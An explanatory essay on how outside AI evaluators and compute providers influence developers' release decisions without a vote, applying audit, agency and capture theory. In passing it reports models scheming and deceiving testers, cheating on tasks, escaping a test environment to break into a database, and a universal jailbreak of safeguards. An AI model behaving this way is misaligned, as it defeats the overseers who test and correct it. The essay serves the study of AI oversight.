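# AI evaluators and compute providers that have no vote in governance decisions

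## What it means to contribute without a vote

Companies that build advanced AI rely on outside organisations to test their models and to supply the computing power to run them. Most of these organisations have no vote on what the company then does. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours, its experts built a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem. An internal OpenAI committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model. This account comes from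 OpenAI's own system card, the report of test results that developers publish with a new model.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns by outside testers. The final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from those campaigns, so the safeguards may well have been sound. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that a company has no obligation to listen to the people who test its models. OpenAI had let AISI look for flaws, but AISI had no role in approving the release.

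A governing body is the group that makes a decision, such as a company board, a committee that approves releases, a regulator or the council of a public consortium. A decision right is a recognised power to vote on, approve or veto that decision. An outside contributor supplies something the governing body needs, such as test results or computing power, but has no decision right. Some contributors are evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models or examine a developer's safety practices. Others are compute providers, the companies and public bodies that supply the chips, data centres or cloud services developers use to train and run their models. These roles can change from one decision to another. Google decides whether to release its own models, but it is an outside contributor when it rents computers to another developer.

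### The organisations

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide do evaluations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aim. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on how to audit AI companies. Faculty is an AI firm that is part of the consulting group Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place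 evaluators inside the developer Anthropic.

The UK and US governments each run an evaluator. AISI has tested models from most of the leading developers, but its findings and guidance are not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses on capabilities relevant to national security. It tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking skills, partly on a version that refused fewer requests than the public one.

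The main compute providers are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google and the chip designer Nvidia, and they tend to hold several roles at once. Transformer reported that in April 2026 Anthropic expanded a deal with Amazon that brings it up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, a $5 billion investment and perhaps $20 billion more later. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time cloud supplier, has also partnered with AISI since May 2026 on research into dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

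### Four positions around a decision

A supplier under contract delivers a service on agreed terms. An adviser gives an opinion that the governing body may ignore. A non-voting observer reads the board papers and attends meetings, as Microsoft did for a time on OpenAI's board. A voting member shares in the decisions and takes on the legal duties that come with the vote. These are the usual arrangements, and a contract or charter can change any of them.

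| Position | Can see | Can say | Can withhold | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier under contract | What the contract provides for | Its findings to the client; to the public only as far as the contract allows | Further work or supply, within the contract's terms | Nothing formally, though a supplier that is hard to replace can cause delay by stopping |
| Adviser | Whatever the governing body shares | Its opinion, often in private | Its advice and its endorsement | Nothing |
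| Non-voting observer | Most papers and meetings, unless the members exclude it | Comments in the meeting, if the chair permits | Its comments | Nothing |
| Voting member | The full papers for the decision | Arguments and a recorded dissent | Its vote | The decision, if it has a veto or enough others vote with it |

The second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the clearest example of the adviser's position. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel. The panel gave "technical feedback only"; the writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had final responsibility for the text. Governments contributed without a vote in this case, and for good reason, because a scientific report that its sponsors could veto would be worth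 less.

Evaluators usually start out supplying test results and end up giving advice as well. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo recommended against releasing that version, even for use inside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The public learned of the advice because Anthropic included it in the safety report released with the finished model (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo had tested, but it is hard to judge from outside how much Apollo's warning influenced the changes.

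Two suppliers can also have the same formal position but very different influence. A developer may have to stop training if a large compute provider withdraws, whereas losing an evaluator removes a few paragraphs from its system card and perhaps some of its credibility.

### Evaluation, review and audit

People use these three words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who has to decide how far to trust the result.

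In a model evaluation, researchers give a model questions or tasks and analyse what it does, to find out what it is capable of or whether it misbehaves. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 when it discarded them, and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so even an evaluation of the model itself can depend on what the developer provides.

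A reviewer of a company's risk report starts from the company's own argument. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that certain risks from its models are low, and METR examines whether the evidence supports the argument. For the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted text and reviewed two successive versions. In another report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This finding concerns the quality of Anthropic's argument, so METR could have reached it while still believing the risk to be low.

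An audit is more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor therefore needs a standard to measure against and enough access to check what the company says, and must reach a conclusion that third parties can rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust to one where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

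There is no sharp line between a review and an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level, although they also write that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the practice growing. But they acknowledge that current work falls well short, since most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user and most assessments are done only once, on a product that keeps changing.

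Overstating an evaluator's role can do harm. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor's task is narrower. METR had the same problem early on. After it tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023, some people took it for an auditor, and METR issued a correction describing the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally committed to considering its results when deciding on release. It also did not have the final version of GPT-4.

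METR's access has since improved a good deal. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR could use a copy without safeguards and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions as a result of that review, and understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

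### Why outsiders seldom vote

The usual argument for denying evaluators a vote is that it keeps them impartial. If an evaluator voted to release a model, a harsh finding in a later test would count against its own judgement. This is a good reason for excluding evaluators, but it does little to explain why compute providers have no vote, since they have a commercial interest from the start. The concern with them is that a vote would let a supplier steer its customer.

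Confidentiality is raised just as often as a reason to deny outsiders a vote. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of secrecy, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, under a codename. Companies still worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason to limit what outsiders may pass on than to deny them a vote. Board members also see secrets, and they are normally bound by a duty of confidence.

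Competition law is a harder obstacle to giving evaluators and compute providers a vote. The same evaluators work with several rival developers, and the big cloud companies supply some developers while competing with them. A person who voted in two rival companies could pass one's plans to the other or help them coordinate, and US antitrust law generally forbids anyone to serve as a director of two competing corporations. Brundage and colleagues describe an established way to handle such situations, the "clean team", whose members may see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Contributors without a vote are in much the same position.

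A director who votes also owes legal duties to the company and may face claims if the decision turns out badly, a liability that a small nonprofit has good reason to avoid. Staying outside reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours that legally protect good-faith auditors who follow established practice, while still leaving victims someone to hold responsible.

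Good reasons for withholding a vote don't settle what the governing body owes to people without one. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI was responsible for answering the warning, checking the repair and deciding what the public could know. The developer also controls the schedule. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and got four. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of the leading developers, takes a calmer view and describes outside assessments as complementing the work of internal teams where appropriate.

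Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, while Transformer objected to private companies making the final decision. Neither asks for evaluators to have a vote, so the disagreement is less about votes than it may seem. An evaluator with enough time, a right to publish and a right to a reasoned reply might well have more influence than one with a single vote among ten.

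These questions became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House document that contained a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The few dozen organisations that could do this work now have to fulfil that public promise, on terms the companies still largely set.

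## How influence, dependence and capture arise

An organisation without a vote can still determine a decision if the voters know too little to disagree with it, but a board that understands the subject well may ignore its outside testers. Economists and sociologists explained why long before anyone evaluated AI models, mostly by studying companies and financial auditors. Their models apply fairly well to AI, provided one identifies which organisation fills each role.

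### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes projects to her. Neither initially knows the projects' payoffs. Both investigate, and the principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal learns them, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent learns them, she accepts his proposal, because a project picked blindly could turn out far worse. The agent therefore has real authority when he knows the payoffs and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

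Suppose a company's staff understand nine in ten proposals and the committee above them understands only two in ten. The staff then settle the proposals that they understand and the committee does not, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions, although the committee has all the votes. If the committee comes to understand six in ten, the staff's share falls to 36%. Approving what the staff propose is the best choice, rather than a lazy one, for a committee that knows nothing but whose interests overlap to some degree with the staff's.

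When a developer decides whether to release a model, the agent is usually the product team, which wants the release and knows the model best. An evaluator gives the release committee a second source of knowledge, which raises E and reduces the product team's influence. The evaluator can also become the agent. For example, if a test draws on classified knowledge of weapons, the committee may be unable to check the result, and real authority over that part of the decision passes to whoever ran the test. A regulator that works mainly from a company's own reports is in the same position as the committee, with the company as the agent.

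An adviser's influence depends heavily on whether the decision-maker can check what she hears. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it without effort or expense, and soft if it amounts to a mere suggestion. The jailbreak that AISI built for GPT-5.5 was close to hard information, because OpenAI could run it and see that it worked. An evaluator's impression that a model is untrustworthy is soft. Hard information gives even an uninformed decision-maker some power. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model where one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules the harmful project out. She loses nothing by doing nothing in their model, but a developer that delays a release loses revenue, so its committee will find this power harder to use than a regulator would.

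The decider stops listening to the agent once she knows enough herself. In the model, she investigates until (1 − αe) × B equals the cost of a little more effort. B is what her preferred project is worth to her, α is the fraction of B she can expect if the agent gets his way, and e is the chance that he is informed. She therefore checks more when the stakes are high, when the agent's interests are far from hers, or when he is unlikely to know much. Evaluators will probably lose influence as developers learn to run the same tests in-house, even if the evaluators' own work stays as good.

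A principal who can step in only after a project has started is less likely to overrule the agent, because reversing the project causes losses of its own. She will do so only if she would lose more by letting it continue. A finding that would have delayed a release may therefore be too mild to undo one. Whoever makes the proposal also has an advantage when the decision is urgent, since a principal with little time investigates briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve if they get involved only when the documents arrive. They suggest that an agent with a bad project might hold it back to leave less time for checking, though a late proposal could arouse suspicion. SecureBio's lost day of testing left OpenAI's committee with less independent knowledge, whatever the reason for the change.

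In this model, closer checking can reduce the agent's effort, because he puts in less when he expects the principal to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company does best to keep its managers somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates have a reason to show initiative. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes, and closer checking improves behaviour. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Close supervision suits checking whether a developer followed its own written policy. Searching for dangers that nobody has yet described depends on the evaluator's initiative, and the evaluator will show less of it if it expects the developer to disregard its findings.

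The party with the knowledge can also choose how much to help the decision-maker learn. A subordinate gains from a better-informed superior only if he expects to do better under her choice than by relying on his own chance of getting his way. If their interests are far apart, he keeps quiet, but an agent whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to hide anything. A veto over an AI company may therefore make the company less forthcoming towards the regulator who holds it, so a regulator who receives a veto also needs a right of access.

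When the members of a council share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others. One of them is more likely to use a veto if they want different things, but a well-informed agent may also be able to exploit their disagreements. A public consortium with a dozen governments on its council could therefore give its technical staff more real authority than a single ministry would.

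To find out who has real authority in a given case, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the decider overrules the agent and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. The count needs a correction, because agents don't propose what they know will be rejected.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

An evaluator's influence is worth little if its findings are wrong or stay in a drawer. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. It comes down to one multiplication:

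audit quality = chance of discovering a fault × chance of reporting it once discovered

An evaluator that would discover a given fault 60% of the time and report it in half of those cases has a quality of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, meaning the public would hear of the fault 30% of the time. Better access might raise the chance of discovery to 0.9, which would raise quality to 0.45. More independence might instead raise the chance of reporting to 0.9, which would raise quality to 0.54. Both reforms together would raise it to 0.81. This gain of 0.51 is larger than the sum of the separate gains (0.15 and 0.24), because a more independent evaluator would also report more of the extra faults that better access reveals.

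The two factors can also move in opposite directions. A developer may grant deep access as a favour that it can withdraw, and the evaluator may then hesitate to publish anything that puts the access at risk. If discovery rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while reporting falls from 0.5 to 0.3, quality drops from 0.30 to 0.27. With discovery at 0.9, quality improves only if the chance of reporting stays above one third. This trade-off is the central worry about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

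DeAngelo's definition suits faults that are either present or absent. The other widely cited definition, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), allows for degrees, because it describes higher audit quality as greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is good. Audit quality is hard to measure under either definition, since nobody can count the faults that no auditor found. Rajgopal and colleagues used allegations against auditors, which they collected by hand from US securities regulators' enforcement releases and from class actions that courts had not dismissed. There is no comparable body of cases for AI evaluators yet, so the 0.6 and 0.5 above are only illustrative, and nobody could currently replace them with real figures.

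### Buying silence

How likely an evaluator is to report depends on what it stands to gain or lose by reporting. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Jean Tirole (1986) modeled a supervisor between a principal and an agent. The agent knows how productive he is, but the principal sees only the results. A productive agent can therefore pass off an easy job as a hard one and collect pay for effort he never made. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the truth, which she can hide but not forge.

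The agent gains from buying the supervisor's silence only when she has found evidence that counts against him and would lead the principal to act. Call his gain G, which is the most he will pay. A secret payment may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs him, because taking it is risky or she cannot spend it freely. If each dollar he pays is worth k dollars to her, the largest bribe he would offer is worth k × G to her. The principal can prevent the deal by promising the supervisor at least that much for reporting the evidence. The principal pays only when a report arrives, and can lower the amount she must promise by reducing k or G.

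In AI, the developer is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever relies on the evaluation: a board, a regulator or the public. G might be several months of sales from an earlier release. For a cash bribe k is low, but a follow-on contract, early access to the next model or a job offer is legal and loses little of its value in the transfer. The larger difficulty is that in Tirole's model the principal writes the supervisor's contract, whereas when a developer commissions an evaluation voluntarily, the developer writes it and the public has nothing to offer in return for an honest report. Who chooses and pays the inspector also matters in practice: pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully after an experiment stopped the factories they inspected from choosing and paying them.

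Later work covers deals that are harder to detect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the case where the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An evaluator that agrees to leave a sensitive topic out of its tests has made a similar bargain, perhaps without realizing it. Requiring it to publish all its findings won't help, because it has no findings on that topic. In DeAngelo's terms, the bargain lowers the chance of discovering a problem without changing the chance of reporting one that is discovered.

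A reward for reporting also works best with proof that others can check, since an evaluator paid for vague suspicions would have a reason to report many of them. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, examines a supervisor whose information is soft, meaning that others cannot verify it. If she were risk-neutral, the principal could give her the profits and losses of the whole operation and let her act on what she knows. A risk-averse supervisor needs some insurance, and how easily she and the agent can collude then depends on the amount at stake, the accuracy of her inspections and how risk-averse she is. Most AI evaluators are small and could not survive one very bad year, so they fall into the risk-averse group.

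### An invented example of the choice

An evaluator with no dishonest intention could still have a financial reason to stay silent, as this example with invented figures shows. The evaluator has found a serious fault in a client's model. It expects $5 million of future profit from this client, and an adverse report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, so reporting has an expected cost of 0.40 × $5 million = $2 million. If the evaluator stays silent, there is a 10% chance that people discover the fault and learn that the evaluator knew about it. It would then lose $12 million of business elsewhere, so silence has an expected cost of 0.10 × $12 million = $1.2 million, which is $0.8 million less than reporting.

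| Case | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.0m | $1.2m | Silence |
| Added risk of losing the client is 10 points, not 40 | $0.5m | $1.2m | Reporting |
| Chance of exposure is 25%, not 10% | $2.0m | $3.0m | Reporting |
| Business at stake elsewhere is $3m, not $12m | $2.0m | $0.3m | Silence |

The evaluator does better by reporting a bad result when doing so adds less than 24 percentage points to the risk of losing the client, or when the chance of exposure if it stays silent is above about 17%. A contract that the client cannot end early reduces the risk of losing the client. Exposure becomes more likely if a second evaluator tests the same model or the law protects staff who speak up. Tirole's remedy would be to pay the evaluator more than $0.8 million for the report, but few people would trust an evaluator that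 earned a bonus for bad news.

The last row of the table gives DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms. An auditor with many clients risks losing all of them if it hides a fault for one, while an auditor that depends on a single client has little else to lose. By this reasoning, a young evaluator with one big customer is the most exposed to pressure from that customer, however principled its founders are. The argument has a gap, though, because a large firm may also have some very large clients.

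Evaluators usually choose how bluntly to describe a fault, and whether to put it in the summary or an appendix, rather than whether to report it at all. Mild wording loses them less goodwill, and if the fault later causes harm, nobody can easily prove that they meant to hide it. This makes the expected loss from silence much lower than the table shows, so most of the damage probably comes from how evaluators word their findings.

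### Dependence, exit and voice

An organisation can depend on outsiders for more than money. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) explains organisations' behaviour by their need for resources that others control. It builds on the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that A has power over B to the extent that B needs something from A and cannot get it elsewhere. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list three conditions from the book for this kind of power. The resource has to matter, its owner has to be free to withhold it, and there have to be few alternatives. Every organisation needs electricity, for example, but the electric company has little power over its customers because it cannot simply refuse to supply them. A resource can also be a tiny part of the budget and still be critical,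 if the organisation could not carry on without it. A cloud company usually meets all three conditions when a developer is in the middle of training a model on its servers. An evaluator meets them only if the developer needs its approval and no more lenient evaluator would do.

Dependence often runs both ways. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher had no other customer of that size. Such relationships may be stable, or one side may exploit the other's existing investment, which economists call hold-up. Davis and Cobb rank the ways of managing dependence from least to most binding: finding a second supplier, forming associations or alliances, giving someone from the other side a board seat, and merging. Pfeffer and Salancik expected companies to offer board seats to suppliers they depended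 on. By the 1990s this was rare among major buyers and suppliers in the United States, and Davis and Cobb report that executives mostly thought it a bad idea because directors owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company whose board they join.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to the decline of an organisation they deal with by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Complaints carry more weight from someone who could credibly leave, but someone who has left can no longer complain from within, and those who care most about quality may be the first to go. An evaluator that refuses further work gives up its access and may make room for a less demanding one, so it has good reason to stay. Hirschman also described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War stayed and became accepted as the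 house dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. An evaluator whose warnings appear in every system card but never delay a release may be in much the same position.

### How a relationship drifts

Capture is a lasting shift in an outsider's judgement towards the party it is meant to check. It can happen through a series of reasonable steps, and this is a greater danger than outright bribery. There are five main routes.

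| Route | What changes | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One client comes to pay for a large part of the evaluator's work | The largest client's share of income, and contracts that come up for renewal soon after a report |
| Access | The evaluator's research comes to rest on access that the developer can cut at will | Access that shrinks after a critical report, or that has no written terms |
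| Careers | Staff hope to work for the company they inspect | Moves between the two organisations, and how soon they follow an evaluation |
| Shared outlook | Evaluators come to regard the company's habits as normal | Reports that adopt the company's terms and thresholds without arguing for them |
| Information from the inspected party | Conclusions rest on data that the company selected | Key findings that cite company data or a company's written assurance, with no independent check |

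Career hopes and a shared outlook can influence an evaluator without any decision by its management. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still employ a researcher who hopes to work for that developer next year. That researcher has a personal reason to avoid an adverse report, which no rule on fees will remove. A shared outlook is even harder to detect because the people who hold it are sincere. Emerson described how the weaker party in a relationship can change its own values to make the stronger party's demands less painful. Jaquette points out that this makes giving in feel better but leaves the imbalance unchanged. For example, an evaluator that used to resent short deadlines may come to believe that a few days are enough. Researchers have studied similar effects in bank examiners who work in the banks they supervise.

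An inspected company's opportunities to deflect outside control come mostly from supplying the information. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, draws on Pfeffer and Salancik to list ways in which organisations do this. They create the impression that they have already met a demand, suppress information or make it hard to obtain, bring in their own experts, and try to set the criteria by which others will judge them. A developer can do most of this without lying if it chooses the benchmark, the threshold and the version of the model for an evaluation. Nienhüser also explains that giving in to one demand encourages others, because people take it as evidence that the next demand will succeed. An evaluator that accepts one doubtful redaction (the removal of a passage before publication) should therefore expect requests for more.

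None of the signs in the table proves capture. An evaluator may find fewer faults each year because the models have become safer, and in any young field people move between the same few employers. A better test is to give the same model to a second evaluator with no ties to the developer and compare the findings. If the first evaluator repeatedly misses or softens what the second reports, the innocent explanations become much less likely.

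### What the models leave out

These models treat the evaluator as a business, but many AI evaluators are nonprofits with staff who took the job because they worry about AI. Such people may publish a finding even when the loss would make publishing irrational under these models. But a mission can also be a reason to keep quiet. Someone who believes that good evaluations will prevent a catastrophe has a strong motive to preserve access to the next model, even if that means softening the report on this one. Knowing that an evaluator has good intentions therefore helps a governing body less than it might hope in predicting how the evaluator will act when access is at risk.

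The invented example also accounts poorly for reputation with the public. It counts lost business, but an evaluator whose main asset is its credibility might not survive exposure at all. Credibility also gives the evaluator some power over the developer, because the developer benefits little from the approval of an organisation that everyone expects to approve. But the public can reward an honest evaluator only if it hears what the evaluator found, and it often doesn't when the work is confidential.

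DeAngelo's formula also doesn't account for false alarms. An evaluator that condemned every model would discover and report every fault, and so score a perfect 1.0. Financial auditors have detailed standards that define a breach, but AI evaluators often have to argue first about what counts as one. METR, for instance, got widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

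The evidence for the models is uneven. Nienhüser considers resource dependence well confirmed on the whole. Davis and Cobb are more cautious, because the early studies of mergers and board ties compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries may not hold for individual companies. Aghion and Tirole concede that there is little systematic evidence on real authority, because nobody has a good way to measure it. They also assume that the principal knows when she is uninformed. Their model therefore doesn't cover a committee that feels well informed after reading a summary written by the product team, but isn't.

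## Choosing an evaluator and paying for its work

An evaluator has less reason to soften a report when the company it inspects can neither replace it nor cut off its income. Whoever sets up an evaluation therefore has to decide who appoints the evaluator and who pays it. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other. METR, for example, takes no money from Anthropic but works inside the company only because Anthropic invited it.

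### Who appoints the evaluator

Leading developers mostly choose their own evaluators. Experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI even approves each member of the teams that assess it.

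A developer has decent reasons for wanting a say in who does the evaluation. It knows which skills the work needs, and it has to check people's backgrounds before letting them read its source code. But a right to reject anyone for any reason also lets it exclude the researcher most likely to find a problem. It could keep the background check and give up the wider discretion by agreeing to give its reasons for each refusal and let a third party settle disputes.

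Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators of its most advanced models. Evaluators must have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model only pretended to be well behaved. They must also be economically and operationally independent of the company, have sufficient access, and be free to publish. Outsiders can compare each appointment with these published conditions, but Anthropic decides whether a candidate meets them.

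Letting a developer choose its evaluator can also bias the results, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten competent evaluators could test a model, and three use methods that would miss a particular weakness. A random draw would pick one of those three 30% of the time, but a developer that knows their methods could pick one every time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

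A second option is for the company to pick from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A list keeps out incompetent evaluators, but the company can still choose the most lenient one listed. US regulators have kept a list of recognised credit-rating agencies since 1975, and sellers of mortgage securities still shopped among the agencies for good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

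Assignment by a third party removes that opportunity. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission to study, and the commission never adopted the scheme. AI has only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and only a handful know biological weapons well, so a simple lottery could pick a team that lacks the right expertise or already works for the developer. A regulator could instead draw from evaluators qualified to assess the risk in question and let the developer object on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Until a regulator has that power, a developer could appoint one evaluator and let an outside body appoint a second for the same model.

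### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on both choices comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). State rules required these plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings tended to be just below the legal limit.

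The researchers moved about half the plants, at random, to a new system with four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed closely with the back-checks.

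Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than any difference between good and bad firms. The plants also cut their emissions modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

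Because the four changes came as a package, a governing body can't learn from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve if the company still paid the auditor, or how much central payment would achieve if the company still chose the auditor. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the other changes, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks.

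The effect would probably be in the same direction for AI, but probably not the same size. Many Gujarat auditors were inventing readings, which left much to improve, whereas AI evaluators regularly publish findings that embarrass their hosts. The plants also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity, and few AI evaluations are backed by a similar threat. Finally, auditors could compare a particulate reading with a legal limit, while an evaluator who doubts a developer's safety argument is making a judgement.

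Back-checks may be easier in AI than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can save the exact version of a model so that a second team can rerun a sample of the tests on it. The rerun would check the first team's measurements but not the conclusions it drew from them. Back-checks would need a fund to pay the second team and a developer willing to give it access.

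### When the rated company began to pay

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation because a rating is an expert opinion about what might go wrong. Rating agencies originally sold their opinions to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between these dates by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. A change in the quality of the bonds therefore could not explain a change in the difference between the two agencies' ratings.

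While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying S&P in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only where the conflict of interest was larger, among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, so a general change in S&P's standards is unlikely to explain the rise. The study does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P might have been too strict before 1974, and issuers who pay may also share more information.

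If AI evaluators respond the same way, leniency should appear first with the largest clients and the most doubtful models, where the public most needs a strict evaluator. It might not show up in an average over all of an evaluator's reports. But rating agencies had an advantage that AI evaluators lack, because many investors would not buy a bond without a rating. A developer can often release a model with no outside evaluation, which gives it a stronger position in bargaining over the fee and other terms.

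### Five sources of money

Charging the developer a fee is the quickest way to pay for an evaluation, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But the evaluator then risks losing a client, and in the invented example of the $5 million client, staying silent cost less than speaking up would have. Free use of models, or credits to pay for it, saves the evaluator money without appearing as income. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it has to please its donors.

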